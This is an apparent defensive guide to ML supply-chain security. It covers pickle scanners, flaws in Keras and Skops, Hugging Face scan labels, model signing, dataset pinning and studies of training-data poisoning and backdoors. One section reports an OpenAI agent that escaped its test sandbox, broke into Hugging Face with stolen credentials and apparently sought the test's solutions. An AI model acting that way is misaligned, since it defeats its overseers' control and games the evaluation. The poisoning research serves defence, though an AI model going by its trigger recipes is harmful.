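Fickling has a general safety check and a separate machine-learning mode with a list of functions that common AI libraries need. Trail of Bits tested that list. *DITTO* describes a default list that permits only a few basic Python types, such as sets, which would explain why Fickling flagged almost every real model in the paper's test. A team that tries Fickling should turn on the machine-learning mode and run it on models the team already uses before relying on it.

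Researchers also have to decide how serious a warning must be to count as a flag. Hugging Face had labeled 8,859 of the popular pickle files, 5,840 as "safe", 2,998 as "caution" and 21 as "unsafe". A team that investigated every "caution" and "unsafe" file would review 34% of them, compared with 0.2% if it investigated only the "unsafe" ones.

#### Files that a scanner cannot read

*DITTO* calculates each scanner's error rates only from the files it could read. ModelScan could not read 218 of the 1,051 files, so its low false alarm rate leaves out those files. Ali and Case instead counted a malicious file as missed if the scanner failed on it, which is why Fickling missed 98% of malicious files in their test. Fickling read 99% of the files in the *DITTO* study.

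The same problem can arise in a team's build pipeline. According to PickleScan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the tool returns 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it finds some and 2 if the scan fails. A pipeline that stops only on code 1 will accept every file that PickleScan cannot read.

#### Different mixtures of files

Many studies summarise a scanner's performance with an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious. *SafePickle* (2026) reports F1 scores from 7% to 63% for ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal on its own set of 727 files. ModelScan scored 86% in Ali and Case's test.

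A scanner's F1 score depends partly on the share of test files that are malicious. PickleScan scored 88% in Ali and Case's test, where a quarter of the files were malicious. With the same error rates, it would score about 72% on the *DITTO* files, of which 9% were malicious. A team comparing scanners should therefore use the two error rates rather than F1 scores from different tests.

#### How far to trust DITTO's own result

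DITTO's researchers tested it against three other scanners, and it made the fewest errors. However, they designed the test partly around files that defeat other scanners. The test included two attacks they had invented and seven malicious files that none of the other three scanners could read.

DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model makes the final judgement. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones per run. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no errors. The default model produced 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of those its verdict contradicted its own reasoning. An update to the language model could change the results even if DITTO stays the same, so a team would need to keep some test files and scan them again after each update.

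### When "safe" means that nobody looked

Some file formats are meant to avoid the dangers of pickle, and Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code. Digregorio and colleagues tested both kinds of protection in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They also surveyed people who share models, asking how safe these protections seemed to them.

#### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

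The researchers read the source code of two libraries advertised as offering safer loading. One was Keras, with its `safe_mode` setting. The other was Skops, Hugging Face's library for sharing models built with scikit-learn, a popular toolkit for simpler kinds of machine learning. They found six flaws, each of which let a malicious model run code on the user's computer.

| Library | Flaw | CVE | Fixed in |
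|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | A model's configuration could name an outside Python function as a layer of the network | CVE-2025-1550 | 3.9 |
| Keras | A model could misuse Keras's own functions, including one that turns off safe mode | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | 3.11.3 or earlier |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on older .h5 files, and Keras gave no warning | CVE-2025-9905 | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | A model could reach parts of Python that the user had not approved | CVE-2025-54413 | 0.12.0 |
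| Skops | Skops checked one function name but called a different function | CVE-2025-54412 | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | The tool for writing model cards could load a file as pickle without telling the user | CVE-2025-54886 | 0.13.0 |

Both libraries describe a model in JSON, a plain text format that cannot run anything by itself. They then turn that description into working Python objects, and the flaws were mostly in the checks at this stage. A format that can describe almost any Python object therefore carries some of the same risk as pickle, even if the file looks like plain data. Safetensors avoids this risk.

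Google's security team at first declined to treat the .h5 problem as a flaw. It told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection and added that "models are code". The Keras developers later fixed the problem.

An ordinary SCA tool can find all six flaws, but the fixes may take a long time to reach users. After Keras 3.9 came out, people still downloaded some Keras 2 releases from 2023 more often than most newer ones.

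#### The test of Hugging Face's scanners

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded a malicious model for each flaw, along with some simpler Keras models for comparison. They did this several weeks after the CVEs became public, so the scanners' makers had had time to respond. PickleScan labelled every file "not a pickle", and the antivirus program ClamAV found no issue in any of them. The other results were:

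| Uploaded model | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras: outside function | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras: misuse of its own functions | Suspicious | Still in the queue | None |
| Keras: older .h5 file | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops: unapproved parts of Python | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Skops: wrong function name | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
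| Skops: file loaded as pickle | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer in a .keras file | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer (two files) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer (two files) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face labelled two files containing working attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners could read the Skops format. Protect AI marked both files "No issue" rather than unsupported. JFrog's result, "not a model", was more accurate, but Hugging Face's final label did not reflect it.

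The final label is the most severe one that any scanner gives. This helped with the first Keras attack, which only Protect AI caught, but it also meant that one scanner's mistake was enough to mark a harmless model as unsafe. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes JFrog's tool as built to reduce false positives by analysing any code it finds, but the tool flagged both harmless files with Lambda layers.

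The test used only 11 distinct files, so it cannot give reliable error rates. It does show that a file in an unsupported format could be labeled "Safe". Some details may have changed since then. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that Hugging Face now also displays its results, and ModelAudit lists Skops among the formats it can scan.

A missing label is no more informative. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans each file whenever the publisher changes the repository. If a file has no result, the scan may be waiting, in progress or broken. *DITTO* found no valid result for 685 of 9,544 popular pickle files (7%). Before relying on a "safe" label, a team should open the detailed results and check that at least one scanner supports the file's format.

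#### What 53 users believed

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people. Of the 53 who had shared or loaded models, 33 worked mainly in AI and nine in cybersecurity. The researchers did not tell participants that the survey was about security. They showed them short programs that loaded a shared model and asked how comfortable they would be running each one, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Program | Average comfort | Worried that the model could run code |
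|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| PyTorch, full model | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights only | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

Safe mode had the larger effect, although its protection had several gaps. Its name may be part of the reason, but the PyTorch option also required users to get the model's code separately, which some users may have seen as an extra risk. Of the 53 people asked, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with a built-in scanner, such as Hugging Face.

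The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The survey also measured how comfortable participants felt, not what they did. Even so, a security team should not assume that developers who turn on a "safe" setting know what it doesn't protect against.

### How many alerts are real

Malicious models are rare in every large scan. Ali and Case found 41 in 105,000, or about one in 2,600, and their count of real malware was two, or one in 52,500. They also cite an earlier study that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. These counts exclude any malicious models the scanners missed.

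To check what ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and the researchers confirmed by hand that eight of those were malicious. The other 557 were harmless. ModelShield had missed three of the eight malicious models.

Neither researcher reports how long the checking took, so the table uses an assumed 5 to 30 minutes for a reviewer to read an alert, find the suspicious function and decide whether it belongs there.

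| Time per flag | Time for all 565 flags | Time per malicious model found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 47 hours | 6 hours |
| 15 minutes | 141 hours | 18 hours |
| 30 minutes | 283 hours | 35 hours |

At 15 minutes per flag, the review would take one person nearly four working weeks. A company that screens thousands of models would have to reduce the number of flags first, for example by using one scanner instead of four or by rejecting all pickle files.

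If a small team adds 100 models a year and sees the same rates, it will get about six flags a year and spend less than an hour and a half reviewing them. But it will encounter a malicious model only about once every 12 years. By then its reviewers will have dismissed about 70 false alarms and may well dismiss the real threat too. A written rule can help, such as refusing any flagged model until someone has identified the function that caused the alert and explained why the model needs it.

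A more accurate scanner improves the odds, though not as much as its test results suggest. Let *p* be the share of models that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious models that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it flags. The chance that a flagged model is malicious is then

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In Ali and Case's test, 83% of PickleScan's flags were correct, because a quarter of the files were malicious. If only one model in 2,600 were malicious, about one flag in 170 would be correct at the same error rates. For DITTO, which caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, about one flag in 20 would be correct. These are rough estimates, since the error rates come from pickle files and many models use other formats.

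### Teams that use only well-known publishers

For a team that downloads models only from established publishers, malicious files should be rarer still, and an even larger share of flags will be false. The closest evidence is *DITTO*'s survey of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories, all less than a year old and with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The researchers inspected all 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them harmless. They also found nothing malicious in the 685 files without a valid scan result, but they did not inspect the thousands labelled "safe" or "caution".

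Such a team would also have fewer files to scan. Only 929 of the popular repositories, or 9.3%, contained pickle files, so a team with 100 such models would expect about nine to need a pickle scanner. By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged 51,700 models, equivalent to 3.7% of the 1.41 million repositories it had scanned. That is about 90 times the share that ModelShield found to be malicious in 2026. The two scans covered different periods and models, but the size of the gap suggests that most of Protect AI's flags were also on harmless files.

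Even if a scanner flagged all nine pickle models, the team could review them in 2 hours 15 minutes, at 15 minutes each. It could often avoid a review by choosing a safetensors version of the model from the same publisher.

A model from an unknown publisher isn't safe just because it is popular. The fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found in May had more than 200,000 downloads. An attacker could also take over a genuine publisher's account, so a team should keep automatic scanning on even if it expects every flag to be a false alarm.

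## How can a team confirm where a model came from and load it safely?

A team can use a hash to check whether a model file has changed and a signature to check who approved it. A model scanner can't detect such changes or show who made the file. Most public models have no signature, so the team also needs to load them where malicious code can do little damage.

### What a hash and a signature prove

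A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one originally hashed. This protects against tampering only if the recorded hash comes from somewhere an attacker can't reach. If the retailer downloads its sorting model from Hugging Face and checks it against the hash on the same page, it will detect a damaged download, but an attacker who controlled the page could replace both the file and the hash. A hash the retailer saved in its own inventory in March is better evidence, although the March file may itself have been malicious.

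A digital signature links a file to the holder of a private key. The publisher signs the file with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who breaks into a hub can replace a model there but can't forge the publisher's signature without the private key.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, treats a signature as a claim by a named party. Users first decide whether they trust that party and then check the signature. The simplest claim is that a model has a certain hash. A publisher can also sign an attestation, which is a statement about how it made the model or how the model scored on a test. The signature shows that the publisher made the statement, but the statement may still be wrong. A publisher may also unknowingly sign a malicious file, as LiteLLM did in October.

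### OpenSSF model signing, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a standard for signing models of any format and size, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. The publisher carries out the first four steps and the user the last two:

1. List all the model's files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
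2. Compute a hash of each file. For extremely large files, the tool can hash portions separately.
3. Combine the file paths and hashes into one list, called a manifest, with a standard layout.
4. Sign the manifest and save the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model files unchanged.
5. Check that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected publisher.
6. Compute the hashes again from the files on disk, compare them with the manifest, and reject the model if anything differs.

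Signing the whole list protects the small files too. If the publisher signed only the weights, an attacker could add a malicious chat template or point the configuration to custom code, and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI recommends checking the signature right after download and again just before loading, because someone could change the files in between.

A publisher can sign a model with an ordinary key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that doesn't require storing a long-term key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service gives the publisher a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model and records the signature in a public log. A company can use the log to discover that an employee has signed a model without permission, but only if someone monitors the log.

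Checking the hash at every load can be slow for the largest models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some exceed a terabyte and proposes hashing them on graphics processors. An ordinary processor, at an assumed 500 megabytes per second, would need about 33 minutes for a terabyte. At that speed, the retailer's sorting model would take about half a second, since its 66 million weights take up about 264 megabytes at four bytes each.

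### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but a team needs other evidence to confirm that it matches Meta's original. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users also download the certificate from NGC, so an attacker who controlled NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A team can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once and using the saved copy for later checks.

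IBM signs its Granite language models, although IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still describes signing as experimental. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, the user checks that the signature belongs to a particular IBM email address. For Granite 5.0 and later, the check uses a root certificate from DigiCert, a company that issues certificates to many organisations. The user also has to compare the certificate fingerprints in the output with the ones IBM publishes. Without that comparison, a successful check might show only that some DigiCert customer signed the model.

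Red Hat signs models that it distributes as container images. Google's model hub Kaggle has tried automatic signing, and OpenSSF describes a prototype that signs each model during the normal upload. Automatic signing would be much easier for publishers, but it can't detect a change that someone made before the upload.

The share of public models that are unsigned is probably still very high, though there seems to be no recent count. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%. Signed commits, an older method, identify who made each change to a repository, so the study would not count a model signed under the later OpenSSF standard.

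Outsiders also had trouble checking the few signed commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not make its users' public keys available, so the researchers had to rely on the "verified" label on its website, which offers little protection if an attacker controls the site. Most publishers do not usually sign their models, but a missing signature is a reason to reject a model from a publisher that usually does.

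### Copies that the maker did not sign

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Someone other than the model's maker often produces this copy, and the maker's signature doesn't cover it because quantization changes the files. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature doesn't prove that they converted the original faithfully.

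Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders could check such conversions, which requires repeating them and getting exactly the same bytes. Of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained usable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to reproduce the files exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for details such as the compiler and its settings. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them.

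The missing records aren't evidence that anyone tampered with the copies. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories and succeeded with only one using the model card alone. Once they added two missing details, the precision chosen for each part of the network and a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of the eight files matched exactly on ordinary x86 processors.

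A near match is weaker evidence than an exact one. Liu and Tsai also tested whether statistics could distinguish tampering from harmless rounding differences by comparing legitimate copies with altered ones. The method detected evenly spread changes once there were enough of them, but missed a targeted edit to one part of the model.

A team can avoid the problem by downloading the maker's original model, verifying it and quantizing it in-house. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the same program on the same machine produced identical files every time, so the team can repeat its own conversion later if it keeps the program, settings and input files.

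### Lookalikes and abandoned names

Anyone can create a key and sign a fake model with it, so a signature protects a team only if the team knows whose signature to expect. The safest way to find an unsigned model is to follow a link from the maker's website instead of searching the hub. The team can then save the exact account name and compare it with the name in any later request. The fake OpenAI release from May would have failed this check.

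The takeover of an abandoned name is harder to notice because the name in the team's code is correct. Suppose example-lab deletes its account and the hub lets someone else register the name. The new owner could create another repository called `example-lab/mail-sorter`, and any program that loads the model by name would get the new owner's files. Old tutorials and scripts would still point to it.

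A pinned commit protects against this. The commit identifier is calculated from the repository's contents and history, so the new owner can't practically put different files under the old identifier. Instead, the download fails, which alerts the team to the change. If the retailer has its own copy of the model, the application can keep running while someone investigates.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* reported in 2023 that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission could change all of its models. An attacker who stole one such member's password could therefore publish a malicious version of a model under the organisation's name.

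### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems while OpenAI was testing how well it could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face concluded in a later report that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to the test (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

The agent escaped from OpenAI's test environment through an unknown flaw in a package proxy, the server that fetched outside software for it. It then submitted a malicious dataset configuration to Hugging Face. One flaw let the configuration read passwords and keys from a processing server, and another let it run code there. The agent used stolen credentials to reach other internal systems.

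Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and had verified that its software packages and container images were clean. The later report found that the agent had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that the attack had affected no other public models or datasets.

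This is reassuring but isn't proof. The July disclosure doesn't explain how Hugging Face checked its public models. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the agent gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code and opened a request to change it. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages and images matched their expected hashes. No outside investigator had confirmed these findings when noze wrote its summary. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly distinguishes finding no unauthorised package from showing that the attacker couldn't have published one.

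During a breach like this, a customer can still rely on hashes saved elsewhere before the attack. The retailer downloaded its sorting model in March, so it could check any copy downloaded in July against the March hash. It could also rely on a signature if the maker kept the signing key away from the hub. Signing protects the customer only if it refuses unsigned copies, since an attacker could otherwise replace the model and delete the signature. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model is true only under that condition.

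Hashes and "safe" labels on a model hub are much weaker evidence while the hub is breached. A team that first downloaded a model during the attack has no earlier hash to compare. It can look for the same release on the maker's website or another hub, or delay using the model.

Hugging Face also advised customers to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. An attacker who stole a token with upload permission could publish under the customer's name. The retailer only downloads public models, so it could use a read-only token or none.

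### Measures that limit the damage

The measures below can limit the damage if a team has approved a bad file. The setup times are rough estimates for a small team that already uses containers.

| Measure | Setup effort | What it stops | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mirror of approved files | 2 to 5 days, plus regular patching | Downloads of unapproved models, and later changes on the hub | Developers have to wait for approval, and updates arrive later |
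| Pinned commits | 10 minutes per model | Unnoticed updates and taken-over names | Fixes don't arrive until someone changes the pin |
| Conversion to safetensors | 1 hour per model | Code hidden in a pickle file, once the team has removed the pickle | The maker's hash and signature no longer match, and some models need more than weights |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | 1 to 4 hours | Most attempts to call a dangerous function from a pickle | Models that need functions outside PyTorch's short list |
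| Custom code switched off | Half a day to find exceptions | Python code supplied with the model, unless a library bug bypasses the setting | Models with designs that the library doesn't support |
| Container with no credentials or outbound network | 1 to 3 days | Theft of the application's secrets, reverse shells and downloads of further malware | Programs that fetch files at startup or call an outside service |

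#### Using an internal mirror

An internal mirror is a private store that the company's servers get their models from. For a small team, it can be a storage folder that every developer can read but only two people can change. The team can scan each model before adding it. A network rule has to stop production servers from downloading directly from public hubs, or developers in a hurry will bypass the mirror.

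A larger mirroring product can itself be attacked. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that the package proxy the OpenAI agent exploited in July was JFrog's Artifactory, which companies use to store and mirror software. In the release notes for one update, JFrog credits OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. A team that uses such a product has to patch it quickly and shouldn't keep credentials for unrelated systems on it.

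#### Converting a pickle

Someone has to load a pickle to convert it to safetensors, so the team should do the conversion in an isolated container. The team then needs to check that the converted model gives the same outputs as the original on a few test inputs.

Deleting the old pickle is as important as making the new file, because some programs may load the pickle if the safetensors file is missing or damaged. The mirror should therefore contain only the safetensors version. *PickleBall* found that publishers often keep both versions, and repositories with both had about 1.7 billion downloads a month by March 2025. Some popular models offer no alternative to pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded in March 2025.

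#### Loading only weights

PyTorch's weights-only mode allows a pickle to use only a short list of functions. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that was not on the list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

A user can add functions to the list, but has to judge whether each one is safe. Some libraries turn the protection off instead. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its own models need extra functions. A team using such a library may wrongly believe that PyTorch's default still protects it.

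Researchers have also found ways to bypass weights-only loading, so a team should keep PyTorch up to date and use isolation as well. Even when the protection works, the team still has to get the code that defines the network and prepares its inputs separately. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that weights-only sharing shifts trust to this code.

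#### Isolating the model

Isolation is the most useful of these measures against an unknown attack, because it doesn't depend on recognising the file as malicious. The retailer's sorting model only needs to read its own files, receive an email and return a topic, so it can run without a database password or an internet connection. The program that drafts replies needs a key and a connection to the hosted model, so it should run in a separate container.

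Evidence from normal models suggests that this should rarely cause problems. Digregorio and colleagues built RE-MOAT, a tool that monitors how a model interacts with the computer while it loads and runs. They found these interactions to be few and predictable. In tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, RE-MOAT raised no false alarms, and it detected all 31 demonstration attacks. These tests covered attacks on the computer, not changes to the model's answers.

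A container is not a perfect barrier, as the fake Qwen2 malware showed. A malicious model could also waste processing time or return wrong answers without using the network. The team should run the container without administrator rights, limit its memory and processor use, and keep the host system patched.

### PickleBall

PickleBall is a research tool for loading pickles that the weights-only mode refuses. It makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library that creates models, in two stages:

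1. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting from the type of model that the user expects to load. It works out which functions and types of object Python needs to rebuild that model.
2. A modified pickle loader permits only those functions. If the file names anything else, the loader inserts a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it.

The placeholder lets a model load even if it contains an unfamiliar part that the application never uses. PickleBall also keeps a shorter list of functions that a file may call, so a file can be allowed to import a function but not to run it.

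In tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and correctly loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, but did not load the other 51. The best existing restricted loader loaded 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall. PickleBall added about 2.6% to the running time.

Both results depend on the choice of test files. Existing scanners had already identified 82 of the malicious files, so the test contained few attacks designed to avoid detection. The researchers made the other two to evade scanners, and PickleBall blocked those too. The harmless models came from 16 libraries that mostly need more than PyTorch's basic functions, so these models are harder to load than ordinary ones. A team that ran PickleBall on all its pickles might see fewer refusals, but it would probably use the tool only for the difficult ones.

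Setting up PickleBall takes some expertise. The researchers had to make small changes to some libraries' source code before PickleBall could analyse them, and they copied in some missing dependencies by hand. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although the researchers knew of no such attack. If a team has only one or two difficult pickle files, converting them in an isolated container or choosing another model will probably take less work. PickleBall makes more sense for a team that regularly loads new models from the same pickle-based library.

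### A load-and-verify sequence for the retailer

Because example-lab doesn't sign its models, the retailer has no signature to check, but it can sign its own fine-tuned version after testing it. The sequence below assumes that the team has saved version 7 as safetensors and signed the whole folder. The signing certificate comes from a private root certificate that the retailer uses only for models.

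The first script runs on the server before the model starts:

```bash
set -e

python -m model_signing verify certificate \
  --signature /approved/email-sorter-7.sig \
  --certificate_chain /approved/retailer-models.pem \
  /models/email-sorter-7

docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 1000 --cap-drop ALL -e HF_HOME=/tmp \
  -v /models/email-sorter-7:/model:ro \
  retailer/sorter:7 python /app/load.py
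```

Inside the container, `load.py` loads the model:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification, AutoTokenizer

safe = dict(local_files_only=True, trust_remote_code=False)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("/model", **safe)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "/model", use_safetensors=True, **safe
)
```

The first command checks the signature and every file in the folder. If the check fails, `set -e` stops the script before the container starts. The container has no network connection, administrator rights or credentials, and it can read the model but not change it. The Python settings prevent downloads and custom code, and make the load fail if the folder contains only a pickle file.

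This example only tests whether the model loads. In production, the model also has to receive emails, so the team would replace `--network none` with an internal network that allows requests from the application but blocks connections to anywhere else. It should also pin the container image by its hash, because the name `retailer/sorter:7` can later point to a different image.

The Spanish adapter belongs in the same signed folder. Its configuration names the main model it was built for, and some loading functions use that name to download the model from the hub. Without a network connection, loading would stop there, and the team could change the name to point to its own verified copy.

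The signing tool's commands have changed between versions. IBM's newer instructions add the word `certificate` to the `verify` command in NVIDIA's. The team should pin the tool's version, then change one byte of a test model and confirm that the verification script rejects it.

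## What should be checked in a third-party dataset?

A third-party dataset can run code when a program loads it, change after someone has reviewed it, or contain examples that an attacker planted to influence training. A few settings prevent most problems with code and unnoticed changes. Planted examples are much harder to find because they are text like the rest of the dataset.

### Datasets that run code

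Many developers load public data with Datasets, a Python library from Hugging Face. For years, a dataset repository could include a loading script, a Python file that defined how to fetch and read the data. Anyone who loaded such a dataset ran its publisher's code. Hugging Face's *HuggingFace community-driven open-source library of datasets*, an older introduction to the library, explains that scripts were off by default and needed `trust_remote_code=True`. It asked users to read each script first and pin the repository's version. Hugging Face also turned off its website's preview of these datasets because people were abusing it, according to a staff reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

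The library stopped running loading scripts in version 4.0.0. It reads standard formats such as CSV, JSON and Parquet, and normally selects a reader based on the file extension.

Old datasets that load through scripts are still on the hub, and developers still want them. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user gets an error when loading a well-known language dataset, and a reply suggests either a converted copy from another account or an older version of the library. The converted copy is the better choice because the older version allows scripts to run again, but the team has to check who made the copy. To find projects that may still run scripts, a team can check its SCA results for the installed version of `datasets` and search its code for `trust_remote_code`. If there is no alternative to a script, someone can run it once in an isolated container, save the result as Parquet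 and use that copy from then on.

The new rule applies only to `load_dataset`, so it doesn't protect a developer who opens a pickle file from the repository with another tool. Programs that read plain data can also have flaws. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset configuration.

### Datasets that change after review

According to Hugging Face's *Build and load*, `load_dataset` can check four things about a download:

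- the number of splits, which are parts of the dataset such as "train" and "test"
- the number of examples in each split
- the list of downloaded files
- the SHA-256 hash of each file, which is off by default

The default setting is `BASIC_CHECKS`, according to *Loading methods*, BOINC AI's copy of Hugging Face's reference pages. If someone changed the labels on 250 of the retailer's complaints, the default checks would still pass, because the number of examples and the file names would stay the same. Turning on hash checks helps less than it seems to, because the expected hashes usually come from the dataset's own repository.

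The team should therefore pin the version and keep its own hashes. The `revision` setting accepts a tag, a branch or a commit, as Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* explains. A publisher can move a tag or a branch to new data, so only the commit fixes the contents. With an invented name and commit, the retailer's code would look like this:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset

complaints = load_dataset(
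    "example-data/complaints",
    revision="9d3f0c6a5b1e4f7288c1d0a9e3b57f6142ac8e0d",
)
```

Without the pin, two developers can run the same line of code and train on different data, because the library reuses any copy already on the machine. The retailer should also store the files in its internal mirror, in case the publisher deletes them.

#### Datasets that only list web addresses

Pinning doesn't work for a dataset that contains web addresses instead of the content itself, because the content can change while the list of addresses stays the same. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and each user downloads the images separately.

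*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could use this. Some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and give later users different content from what the dataset's maker had seen. At the time, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60.

The same researchers described an attack on Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that many AI developers train on. An attacker could make a harmful edit just before a snapshot, which would then include the edit even if an editor reversed it minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way.

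One defence is for the dataset's maker to publish a hash of each item. But a website may resize or recompress an image for innocent reasons, which changes the hash and makes the user discard a good image. A small team should download the content once, review that copy and train only on it.

### The study of 250 planted documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, so larger models, which train on more text, seemed harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch and tried to poison each one so that it would write gibberish, a harmless behaviour, whenever it saw a certain keyword and behave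 normally otherwise.

Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the keyword and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They trained models of four sizes, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times.

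To measure success, they compared the model's perplexity with and without the keyword. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the output had clearly broken down. With 250 planted documents, the results were:

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Planted share of the text | Approximate rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
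| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The attack worked at every model size, although the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 planted documents. In a smaller experiment, a keyword made a model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the training data.

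Anthropic says it chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and needs no further training before the test. Anthropic does not know whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The experiment also put documents full of random tokens straight into the training data, although such documents are easy to filter out.

#### Poisoned fine-tuning data

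Small teams rarely train language models from scratch, so the study's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time. They found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to answer harmful requests when triggered.

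These counts are not safety limits. In the 1,000-example dataset, changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example alters the model, cut the number needed from 90 to 20. The retailer's sorting model is also much smaller and does a different job.

More training on clean data weakened the planted behaviour. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. But those examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a team that doesn't know about a backdoor can't write them.

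### What later studies add

Behaviour more harmful than gibberish seems to need far more planted text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in models of up to 4 billion weights, then trained them on clean data to work as agents. When 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, the largest model took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. With the second kind of trigger and 2,500 planted documents, the rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. That effect was much weaker than in the gibberish study, which used a tenth as many documents, but the clean training had not removed it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

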